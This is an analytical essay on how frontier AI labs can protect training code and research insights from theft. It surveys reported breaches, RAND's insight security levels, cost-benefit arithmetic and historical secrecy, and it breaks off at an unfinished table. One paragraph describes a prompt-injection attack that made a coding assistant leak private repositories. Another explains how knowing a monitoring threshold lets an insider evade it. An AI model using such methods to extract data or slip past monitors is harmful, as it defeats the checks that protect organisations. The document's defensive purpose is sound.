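The most direct report of a leading model's details getting out involves a workplace messaging service rather than a code repository. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its most capable model, according to the Reuters report on NDTV. OpenAI said the intruder had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company.

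OpenAI meant this as reassurance, but if details of its best model were in those channels, every employee could read them. Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, had written an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", to warn that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared it with some board members. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

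The public doesn't know which details the intruder took. GPT-4's parameter count would have been interesting to competitors but of limited use, whereas a list of failed experiments might have saved them months. No competitor is known to have used the information. Several companies matched GPT-4 over the following year or so, but they could have done it with published methods and more computing power.

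OpenAI employees found a recording device on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors allege that an engineer at the company had hidden it behind a television in an executive conference room about two days earlier. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. No court has ruled on the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies foreign subterfuge.

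CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that an engineer allegedly planted a recording device in a room where, according to the Justice Department, staff often discussed confidential research, product plans and business development. Security staff later found a similar device in his bag. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more around the building, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

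Prosecutors have not said what the arrested OpenAI employee meant to do with the recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Reuters reported that the court filing describes his regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. If the allegations are true, he thought that OpenAI executives' conversations were worth a serious risk. As an engineer, he may already have been able to read much of the company's code, so his choice of target doesn't show that he found the code less valuable.

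In October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a startup that sells cyberattack and cyberdefence services to the US government, said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's systems through flaws in other companies' business software. It claimed to have reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed the company's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed part of this. It said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held basic account records and contact details for some customers and partners, but had not reached source code or weights. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

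The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Cathedral didn't claim to have taken code, and Anthropic's published list of what the systems held doesn't establish what was in the Slack messages. Inc. Russia, summarizing a Washington Post report, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the reward program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. There was no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

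Both companies had reasons to describe the incident as they did. Cathedral sells security services and could use a dramatic break-in as advertising, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious, but didn't say they included a training method. Anthropic's use of Slack was already controversial. РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that an Anthropic developer resigned publicly in September and criticized the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services.

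### The cases compared

The table lists the cases by date. "None known" in the last column means no public evidence links a competitor's progress to the incident.

| Case | What got out | General route | The companies' accounts | Gain to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | Intrusion into internal messages | Only channels open to all staff | None known |
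| xAI code, 2025 | Source code, according to xAI | Departing engineers | xAI alleged theft; OpenAI denied receiving or using anything | xAI could not show any in court |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of a client tool | Packaging mistake | Human error; no customer data or credentials | None known |
| Mistral code, May 2026 | About 450 repositories | Malware in shared software | Non-critical repositories only | None known |
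| OpenAI monorepo, July 2026 | Access to much of the company's code | Flaws in a forum and a login system | Limited reading; fixed within a day | None known |
| Mistral code, September 2026 | Probably the files from May | Unclear | No new breach | None known |
| OpenAI recording device, September 2026 | Possibly conversations between executives | An employee, according to prosecutors | No indication that code, weights or customer data left | None known |
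| Anthropic messages, October 2026 | Discussions of advanced models, according to Cathedral | Flaws in outside business software | Limited business systems; no code or weights | None known |

### Why a successful theft might leave no trace

No public case confirms that a frontier lab's training code has reached a competitor. OpenAI's monorepo is the most valuable code in the table, and the people who got into it chose to stop. The lack of a confirmed case does not establish that training code isn't worth stealing or that competitors don't need it.

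Most of these cases are public because somebody wanted attention. Hacktron and Cathedral wanted credit for their skill, TeamPCP wanted a buyer, and xAI wanted damages. An intelligence service that copied a training recipe would want nobody to know, and the hackers in F5's network didn't publicize their intrusion. A list of known cases therefore contains too many thieves who announce themselves, relative to those who can use what they take.

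Companies also don't report every case they know about. The Hacktron break-in became public in September, seven weeks after it happened. According to 张, OpenAI disclosed other incidents that week that it had kept private.

Companies that report a theft have good reasons to make it sound small, because customers, investors and regulators are reading. Some of their statements deserve more trust than others. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach source code is specific enough that evidence could prove it false, which would be embarrassing and perhaps legally dangerous. Mistral's word "non-critical" is a matter of opinion, so it can't be proved false. OpenAI's phrase "no indications" describes only what its investigators had found so far, which depended on how good the company's records were. Attackers and plaintiffs exaggerate because they benefit from making a theft sound large,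 so the truth often lies between the two accounts, though not always in the middle.

Even a theft that gave a competitor exactly what it needed might never be noticed. The field improves so quickly that outsiders would probably take the competitor's next model for ordinary progress. The competitor could truthfully describe its own experiments with the stolen method, and engineers who got the method from a colleague might not know where it came from.

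A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose an observer starts with a probability p that the stolen code was valuable to competitors. If it was, each theft has a probability q of producing a gain that outsiders can see and connect to the theft. If it wasn't, nobody sees any gain. After n independent thefts with no visible gain, the probability that the code was valuable is

p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + (1 − p)]

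If p is 50% and there were three thefts, the probability falls to about 46% if outsiders would notice only one gain in twenty (a q of 5%), and to 11% if they would notice half. These numbers are illustrative, but the xAI case suggests that q is small. xAI had its own records, lawyers and a strong motive, yet it couldn't connect the alleged copying to anything OpenAI did.

The assumption of three thefts may also be too high. The calculation counts only cases in which code reached a competitor able to use it, and the table may include none. Hacktron's researchers weren't training a rival model, and whoever ends up with Mistral's files could be a criminal with no chips. So the lack of visible harm is only weak evidence that the code was worthless. It isn't evidence that the code was valuable either, so these cases give no new reason to believe Amodei's figure.

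The cases are more informative about where secrets are kept. Reuters reported that OpenAI had once kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, the service that hosts its code. Someone who wants to know why a training run used a particular setting may learn more from the discussion than from the configuration file, which records only the number. If a lab moved its training code into a segregated enclave but kept discussing the results in company-wide channels, an intruder could still steal the kind of information OpenAI lost in 2023.

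## What restricting access prevents and what it costs

When a lab restricts a piece of code, some people without access still need to know something about it. In RAND's invented case, Dr. Chen's research depends on knowing how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data. RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) differ in how she gets this information and in what an attacker could get by taking over her account.

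### One request at five levels

The table follows her request through the case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker with her account obtains | Work the request takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic controls | The full recipe, in a chat channel | The recipe and everything else in the channel | One message |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, from the training team's repository | Every team's recipes | One message and a login |
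| ISL2 | A summary of how the results vary with the data | Her own team's files and the summary | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who provides a summary |
| ISL3 | A summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings | Her own team's files and the summary; odd requests raise an alert | The compartment's owner approves, an authorized researcher writes the summary, and software logs the transfer |
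| ISL4 | A similar summary, marked as her copy | Her own team's files and the summary, even with control of all her team's servers | Two people approve, and a special system re-encrypts the summary |
| ISL5 | A similar summary, on a storage device | Her own team's files and the summary, but only after getting into an isolated building | A go-between passes on the request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people handle the transfer |

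ISL2 provides most of the protection against a stolen password, and it requires a short exchange between a manager and a team leader. Below that level, an attacker can reach the recipe with any employee's password, including the most careless employee's.

Above ISL2, Dr. Chen gets much the same summary, but the lab pays for security that makes the arrangement harder to bypass. ISL2 depends on the team leader's judgment, so an attacker who sends a plausible follow-up question from Dr. Chen's account might persuade the leader to send the recipe itself. At ISL3, the monitoring system raises an alert because the training team has never sent anything to Dr. Chen's team before. Someone who asks several compartments for summaries leaves a pattern that security staff can notice.

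At ISL4, software in the operating system tags any document Dr. Chen writes from the summary, so the export limits apply to her own work too. If the summary turns up at a competitor, its markings show whose copy leaked and when. This helps catch a thief and may deter one, but it doesn't recover the information. Research produces a lot of follow-up questions, and at ISL5 each one would presumably go through the whole procedure again.

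A shorter access list also leaves fewer people who could leak. If each of N people has an independent chance q of leaking the recipe in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a thousand, an invented figure, the chance is 63% with 1,000 people, 18% with 200 and 2% with 20. Restricting access probably reduces the risk by less than this, because spies can concentrate on the people who still have access.

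### Rules for everyone else

Each level also has rules that apply even when nobody is requesting access. At ISL2, a lab encrypts the devices that hold its insights, requires approval for browser extensions, trains staff to protect sensitive information and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these measures impose little burden and that many AI developers have probably adopted them already.

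ISL3 bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research, limits copying and screen capture, and requires clear desks in sensitive areas. Security-conscious defence contractors already work under similar rules, but the RAND team expects a lab's staff to notice the change in their working conditions.

At ISL4 the rules extend into employees' private lives. Staff have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. They also have to take vacations, partly so that their absence can reveal anomalies. ISL4 also forbids AI coding assistants that don't run locally. That would be a serious loss for most software companies, but a frontier lab could run its own model inside the enclave.

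ISL5 ends remote work on the protected methods and may require people to live on or next to the site. Security takes priority even during an outage. ISL5 also limits access to people cleared by a single country, and this rule could hurt a lab most. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. An American lab that applied the rule strictly could shut out many of the people most likely to improve its methods.

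Some of these measures take years to put in place, because they need special buildings, background checks and sometimes the government's help. A lab that waits until it has made a very valuable discovery will be too late to protect it at ISL5.

### Where the levels come from

The RAND team based the levels on the literature, its own experience and the judgment of 20 experts. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten contributed separately, and the team interviewed eight. Participants received worksheets two weeks before the workshop on which attacks were feasible and which defences would work. The team converted their yes-or-no ratings into scores from one to five, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders'. If attackers at some level scored much higher than the defences meant to stop them, the team had a reason to strengthen that level.

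The report records what informed people expect. Nobody counted thefts at labs with and without compartments, or measured how much the rules slowed research. The panel was better placed to judge attacks than effects on research, since the report's breakdown of expertise lists four participants in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The workshop also took place before the break-ins of 2026, in which attackers used AI tools to do much of the work.

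The experts agreed on the basic measures of ISL1 and ISL2, the importance of compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most with backgrounds in intelligence considered them essential against a hostile state. Each group may have been generalizing from the attackers it knew best.

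They also disagreed about measures that would hurt productivity and the organization's culture. Both sides generally admitted that strong security was needed and that it would do this harm, but they differed on whether the benefit justified the harm for a particular organization. More security expertise won't settle that, because the answer depends on what the organization's secrets are worth and how much the rules slow its researchers.

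### What separation does not stop

The training team needs access to its own recipe. If a foreign intelligence service recruits someone on that team, compartmentalization protects the lab's other methods but not that recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that planted employees remain hard to detect at ISL4 and describe even the government-style vetting of ISL5 as imperfect.

A lab can make it harder for an insider to act alone. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that it also monitored staff extensively for unusual behaviour. Requiring a second approver can stop an employee from copying a whole repository, but the employee can still remember small details such as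 a learning rate.

Conversation is harder still to control. A skilled spy at a conference talks like an interested colleague rather than asking for secrets, and the researcher may not realize which details of her work are confidential. The training at ISL2 is supposed to help with this. ISL5 forbids staff to discuss the protected methods outside approved areas, even in private conversation.

Employees who leave take what they remember with them. The lab can have them sign confidentiality agreements and remind them of their duties, but it can't check what they say in a new job. Compartments help by limiting what employees learn. If Dr. Chen leaves a lab at ISL1 for a rival, she may remember the recipe. At ISL2 she would remember only how the recipe responds to data, although a competitor might still find that useful.

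Internal AI tools can expose information that access restrictions were meant to protect. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, an AI coding assistant, let attackers extract source code and credentials from private repositories. The attack used prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. According to the court filing that NDTV described, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. An enclave for training code would not have prevented the alleged searches, because they weren't for code.

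### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI has restricted who may know about a project, a practice called "information tenting". While it was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the codename "Strawberry", only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. This account comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarized a Financial Times report of 8 July 2025 that relied on several unnamed people close to the company.

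Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no basis for this. These articles all draw on the same Financial Times report, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. It shows that the rules made work harder for some people, but not how much harder.

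The "everything or nothing" complaint suggests that the tents lacked a way to give outsiders partial information. Dr. Chen gets a summary from someone inside the compartment. Without such an arrangement, every outsider with a reasonable question must either join the project or guess. Letting them all join defeats the purpose of restricting access, and guessing wastes their time. Writing summaries takes up valuable staff time, but it may still be the least burdensome part of the system. OpenAI has since refined its approach, according to Maginative.

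The tents also seem to have restricted conversation more effectively than access to code. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that employees could now access only the projects they had clearance for. Yet anyone who could open the monorepo could see many projects unrelated to their work. Both could be true if OpenAI kept the tented projects in its separate, restricted repositories and left most other code in the monorepo. OpenAI gave Reuters no figures for how many people the restrictions shut out or how much they slow those people down.

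Even perfect access restrictions would have protected o1's main idea only until OpenAI released the product, but they could have protected the details of training for longer.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. This is one former employee's reading of their motives, and OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security. But any lab that slows down to protect its methods while its competitors don't may fall behind them, and its methods may then no longer be worth stealing.

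According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract employees and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. A researcher choosing between two labs may prefer the one where she can read her colleagues' work.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

No lab has published a measurement of how secrecy affects its research. The best numbers come from a much older and broader kind of secrecy. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep their own inventions secret.

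From July 1940 the US Patent Office could suspend a patent application and forbid the applicant to disclose the invention. Applicants could not appeal, and violators eventually faced up to two years in prison. Officials issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the war, covering about one application in 25. They lifted some early and most of the rest on 30 November 1945.

The sudden end makes the effect of secrecy easier to isolate, because an invention from 1940 might stay secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, and looked at how the difference changed during the war. A simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading, because officials picked the more important inventions to keep secret. Secrecy orders delayed the patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half extra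 years on average.

He measured later work that built on an invention by counting citations. Patent examiners made most of these citations, so they show that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, but not that its inventor had read the earlier patent. Among companies without a contract from the wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after the comparison with public patents. In another estimate, the 1945 secret patents received about 1.65 times as many citations as the 1940 ones.

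The difference was largest among patents filed three to four years after the original and then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually built on the secret ideas, but they started late.

Companies were more likely to stop patenting in a field if a larger share of their applications in that field had been made secret, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without a government contract. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

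The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders were ending. We can't tell from this whether foreign spies had the inventions by then.

A secrecy order was far harsher than anything a lab does to its own staff. An inventor under one usually couldn't sell the invention or discuss it with other companies, while a lab that hides its training recipe from most employees can still sell the resulting model. Gross's figures are therefore closer to what the rest of the field loses when a leading lab stops publishing, and they don't estimate the losses a compartment would cause.

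One of his results does bear on compartments. He found no detectable effect of secrecy on citations of patents from the research office's contractors, who could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. Permission to share may explain this result, since it let the people most likely to use an invention learn about it. But the contractors also had a government customer and may have worked on different kinds of problems, which could also explain the result.

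### The dispute at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of compartmentalized research. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own work required. Edward Condon, a physicist and Robert Oppenheimer's deputy at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this would cut the laboratory off from the other sites it had to work with. He resigned on 26 April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back", according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's early organization.

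According to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Groves understood that the scientists' contributions were crucial but saw them as one of many critical components. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, most of whom could build or run their part without knowing how the bomb worked. Condon, by contrast, was thinking about physicists who had to solve a problem nobody had solved. Strict separation may have been right for the factories and harmful for the laboratory.

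Los Alamos was only partly compartmentalized. The army isolated it from the outside world, but Oppenheimer held regular colloquia where his scientists discussed the bomb as a whole. They designed and built the weapons in less than three years, so a large secret project can succeed with compartments. But nobody ran the same project without them, so we can't tell how much they slowed the work.

Open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist there, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Keeping outsiders out did not stop him, because he was authorized to be inside. Narrower compartments might have limited what he knew, but they might also have delayed the bomb.

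A modern lab would find it harder to impose such conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work at a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, answered this kind of worry by saying that the strictest level would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models. But he was talking about model weights, which most employees never need to open. Engineers can't improve training code without reading it, so more people are likely to need access to it, and a lab will find it harder to limit the restrictions to a small group.

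### When a restriction pays for itself

A simple break-even calculation shows how much depends on the size of that group. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose the theft of a secret would cost a lab V, and a restriction lowers the yearly chance of theft from p₀ to p₁. It slows N researchers, each of whom costs the lab c per year, by a fraction s. The restriction breaks even when

V(p₀ − p₁) = N × c × s

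Suppose the theft of a secret would cost a lab $100 million, and restricting access cuts the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 5%. The restriction then prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year. If it slows 200 researchers by 5%, and each costs $1 million a year, the lab loses $10 million in work and gains nothing overall. If it slows only 20 researchers by 5%, the lab loses $1 million in work and comes out $9 million ahead each year. With 20 researchers, the lab would break even at a slowdown of 50%.

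The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If thieves can easily learn the same method through conversation, the restriction might lower the chance of theft only from 15% to 12%. It would then be worth $3 million, which would justify slowing 200 researchers by at most 1.5%. If a repository holds ten such secrets and the same rules protect them all, the benefit could approach $100 million, though it would be smaller if the secrets' gains overlap.

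A secret that rivals discover independently after three months needs protection for only those three months. If the lab keeps the access rules for the whole year, it gets about a quarter of the benefit, $2.5 million, for the full cost. Labs are better at adding access rules than at removing them, so they may often waste money this way.

V is also harder to estimate than it looks. The owner of a stolen method can still use it, so the owner loses only whatever business and lead the rival takes. If the method saves the rival $100 million, the owner's loss could be a few million dollars or several billion.

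Delayed discoveries are probably the most important thing the calculation leaves out. It values lost time at what the lab spends on the researchers, but the lab employs them because it expects their work to be worth more than that. Suppose the lab's methods would normally become three times as efficient each year, and the 200 researchers are responsible for all of that progress. If the restriction slows them by 5%, the methods become only 3^0.95, or about 2.84, times as efficient. By the end of the year, a training run that would have cost $500 million costs about $28 million more, which is nearly three times the benefit of the restriction. If the rules slow only 20 researchers who are responsible for a tenth of the progress, the extra cost is under $3 million, and the restriction still pays for itself.

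The sum also omits the cost of buildings, software and security staff, and the possibility that researchers quit. A researcher who finds the rules unbearable can join a competitor and share the recipe from memory, so a badly designed restriction could raise the chance of the loss it was meant to prevent.

A lab's profits and losses don't include harm to the public. If a stolen method would help someone build a dangerous system, most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, so the method might be worth protecting even when the lab loses money by doing so. Secrecy can also hurt the public, because it keeps useful methods from spreading and leaves fewer people who can read the code and notice something unsafe.

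## Which code justifies a segregated enclave

OpenAI already restricts some of its code. It told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work outside its monorepo.

Outsiders don't know which projects OpenAI keeps out of its monorepo. Reuters also reported that the monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. A lab can therefore no longer hope that a thief will overlook a few valuable lines among millions, so it has to decide which code to move into an enclave.

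### What the labs have said

OpenAI's recent announcements are mostly about finding and repairing weaknesses. On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. Cathedral is a startup that said in late October that it had broken into Anthropic. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI will also pay outside researchers up to four times as much for critical findings. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an earlier sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered hundreds of systems.

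Using AI agents to search code for flaws makes break-ins harder, but it can conflict with an enclave. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* lists two structural advantages that defenders have over attackers, one of which is that defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code. An agent has to read a repository to search it, so a lab that puts its training recipe in an enclave must run a separate copy of the agent inside it or leave that code unsearched.

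OpenAI has also used some of the methods of an enclave. According to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, a short Russian news item from July 2025, the company keeps critical systems offline, requires fingerprint scans to enter some rooms, and blocks internet connections unless they are specifically approved.

The public evidence on Google and Anthropic mostly concerns weights. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) quotes Google's model card for Gemini 2.5, which states that it has "been aligned with RAND SL2", the second of five levels on RAND's older scale for protecting weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier labs in general at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not hostile states. It also reports that Anthropic has adopted two measures at or near level 4, allowing only approved programs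 to run on its computers and limiting how fast data can leave its network.

A good score for weights doesn't mean a lab's methods are equally safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of weights as a starting point that a lab has to add to if it wants to protect its methods. They think a lab that expects thieves to go after its weights might reasonably choose level 4 for the weights and only ISL2 for its methods.

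Model weights and source code need different protection because a limit on outgoing data delays the theft of large files much more than small ones. If a lab set the limit so low that 800 gigabytes of weights would take a year to leave its network, the code for a two-megabyte training pipeline, which is 400,000 times smaller, would still leave in 79 seconds.

### Levels for people

The SL5 Task Force is working out how labs could reach the top level of RAND's security scale for model weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice falls short of that level, and that labs will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate much of AI research.

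*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable attackers. The first revision has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which a lab has to plan years ahead. Besides weights, the standard covers research and software that would help an adversary develop comparable models. Read literally, that could include most of a lab's training code, so the lab would still need a way to identify the parts that matter most.

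The standard also assigns people to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on which models and critical systems they can access. People at SenL-1 go through baseline checks, while at the top two levels the company interviews the person and their references. Monitoring ranges from periodic checks to close observation of what someone does in compartmented systems. Everyone signs a standard confidentiality agreement, but people at the highest levels also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

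These levels show the burden that classifying code as sensitive puts on staff, but they don't define which code is sensitive. If a file is in the enclave, every engineer who needs it may have to go through the interviews and accept the monitoring. Putting ordinary code there would waste that effort and make the most closely watched group much larger.

### A test for each piece of code

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that labs use six properties of an insight to decide whether to compartmentalize it: size, access, medium, observability, transferability and shelf life. They don't turn these into a decision rule, but one way to do so is to ask how each property affects the break-even calculation, which compares the expected loss that a restriction prevents with the extra work it creates.

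The theft of an insight would hurt more if the insight carries over easily to other models, chips and tasks (transferability) and stays valuable for a long time (shelf life). A method that improves any large model and that rivals won't find for two years is a much better target than a trick for a chip the lab will retire next spring.

Medium and observability affect how much an enclave lowers the chance of theft. The medium is where the insight is held, such as source code, documents, slides or somebody's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can learn from the product. If a rival can work out the method by using the model, or if everyone at the lab discusses it freely, locking up the code won't keep it secret.

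Size also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that small insights are harder to secure because one person can memorize them. An enclave can't make twenty people forget one number, but it can protect a list of 300 settings that nobody could recite and anyone with access could copy in a second. Enclaves are therefore most useful for material that is too long to remember and short enough to copy easily.

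The burden of restricting an insight depends largely on how many people need it for their work. The RAND report notes that pretraining insights, which have historically brought large and lasting gains, often require broad access within research teams. The most valuable methods can therefore be among the most burdensome to restrict.

A lab should first ask whether it could remove the danger by fixing the code, which the six properties don't cover. If the danger comes from a password or security flaw in the code, the lab should remove or fix it and doesn't need to hide the whole repository.

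A piece of code belongs in an enclave if no repair would remove the danger, a well-equipped rival would gain a lot from it for at least several months, the rival couldn't easily get it any other way, and few people at the lab need to read it. If the code is sensitive but many people need it, or if a thief would gain less, team-only access is usually enough. That means a separate repository on the company's normal systems, open to the team that maintains it and anyone the team's leader approves. Code that meets few of these conditions can stay open to the company's own engineers, but contractors and AI assistants should get access only when their task requires it.

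### Verdicts for ten kinds of code

The RAND report does not rank kinds of code, and the labs' statements are too general to base a ranking on. The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from the test and from the evidence on leaks, costs and the spread of methods. A verdict is marked "contested" if a reasonable lab could decide differently.

| Code | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
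| Unreleased architectures and training recipes | Enclave | A rival could use them on one model after another. Customers can't see most of the details, and few people choose the settings. |
| Scaling results and experiment logs | Enclave for large runs (contested) | They record which ideas work at frontier scale. Researchers also need them to avoid repeating failures. |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Team-only (contested) | Many people build them, and models outgrow individual tasks. A complete collection is worth much more than one task. |
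| Data-selection code | Team-only (contested) | A rival could run the same filters on its own web pages, but public filters exist and the thief still needs the data. |
| Custom kernels and serving optimisations | Team-only (contested) | They cut costs immediately but often suit only one type of chip. Other teams can use them without reading the source. |
| General training framework | Open internally | Hundreds of engineers may need it, and public frameworks do much of the same work. |
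| Safeguards and monitoring | Team-only (contested) | A reader may learn how to avoid them, but more reviewers would find more gaps. |
| Evaluation sets | Team-only | A test becomes useless if its answers get into the training data. Few people need to read the answers. |
| Product code | Open internally | Competitors can see most of what it does, and the lab can fix its flaws. |
| Client tools | Open internally | Customers already have a copy. |

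The case for the first verdict doesn't require a secret that lasts for years, so it can hold even if Liang Wenfeng is right that closed methods give only a temporary advantage. If only 20 people need the recipe, restricting it is so little trouble that even a few months of protection can be worth having.

Whether to segregate experiment logs is harder to decide. A rival might learn a finding like Chinchilla scaling from a conversation but would need the logs to know how far to trust it. But a researcher at the lab who can't read the logs may spend a month on an approach that a colleague has already seen fail.

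The lab could separate logs by the size of the run. Competitors can repeat small experiments cheaply, so researchers across the lab could share those results. The enclave would hold the results of large runs, which are expensive to repeat, and researchers could use an index outside it to find out whom to ask. The index would have to be vague, because even a list of failed experiments with descriptive titles could help a competitor.

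Graders and environments could be useful to a much larger group of thieves than a pretraining recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference methods may need particular attention because they take little compute to apply. Small teams, or even individuals, could use them to strengthen a public model without a frontier lab's computing cluster. For most environments, the harm from theft would still be commercial, so team-only access seems enough. An environment that trains a model to break into computers is a better candidate for the enclave, even if it would be worth little to another company.

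Data-selection code contains at least two kinds of information. One is the program that removes duplicates and junk, which many engineers may need to repair. The other is the thresholds and proportions that determine the final training data. The proportions are part of the training recipe and should be kept wherever the recipe is kept. If much recent progress has come from better data, as Epoch AI suggests, a lab could reasonably put the thresholds in the enclave as well.

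Other teams often need to run a fast kernel but not to read its source, so the team that maintains it can give them a compiled version to call from their own programs. Someone could reverse engineer the compiled version, but that takes more skill than reading a source file. DeepSeek published some of its kernels, but a company that leads the field has more to lose by publishing its own.

Designers should aim for safeguards that work even against someone who has read them, as Kerckhoffs would probably have wanted. But nobody knows how to write a filter that blocks every dangerous request and allows every harmless one, so a careful reader may always find a gap. The lab can change a leaked rule only if it learns of the leak. Limiting access gives some protection in the meantime, as long as enough independent reviewers can still examine the code.

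Code that detects theft by employees is the clearest case for restricting access to safeguards. If it raises an alarm when someone copies more than 500 files in an hour, an employee who knows the rule can copy 499 without setting it off. The engineers who maintain the code need to know the threshold, but the people it monitors don't.

Evaluation sets also need protection from the lab's own staff. Engineers who can see the questions may tune the model to them, even without meaning to, and then the score no longer measures ability. Engineers need only the results and perhaps a few sample questions. A set that contains dangerous material, such as detailed answers about making a pathogen, belongs in the enclave because anyone who reads it could misuse it directly.

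Client tools may contain valuable scaffolding, but customers can already run and study them, as they could with Claude Code before its source leaked. Keeping a public tool's source from the lab's own engineers makes little sense. The lab could keep unreleased features within the product team until launch.

### Splitting a framework from its settings

Repositories often mix these kinds of code, and a lab that sets one access rule for a mixed repository may restrict too much or too little. Suppose a lab has a training framework of 200,000 lines. About 300 engineers work on it, fixing crashes, adding support for new chips and making training faster. The same repository contains 300 lines of settings for the lab's next model, and only 20 of those engineers need the settings.

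Suppose, as in the earlier example, that theft of the settings would cost the lab $100 million and that an enclave would cut the yearly chance of theft from 15% to 5%. The enclave then prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year. Each engineer costs $1 million a year and works 5% slower under the enclave's rules.

If the lab moves the entire repository into the enclave, it slows 300 people and loses 300 × 5% × $1 million, or $15 million, of work. If it moves only the settings, the 20 people who use them lose $1 million of work. The other 280 will sometimes be delayed because they can't see the real settings. If this takes up half a percent of their time, that adds $1.4 million. Maintaining the boundary between the two repositories might cost another $1.6 million.

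| Arrangement | Expected loss prevented | Yearly cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
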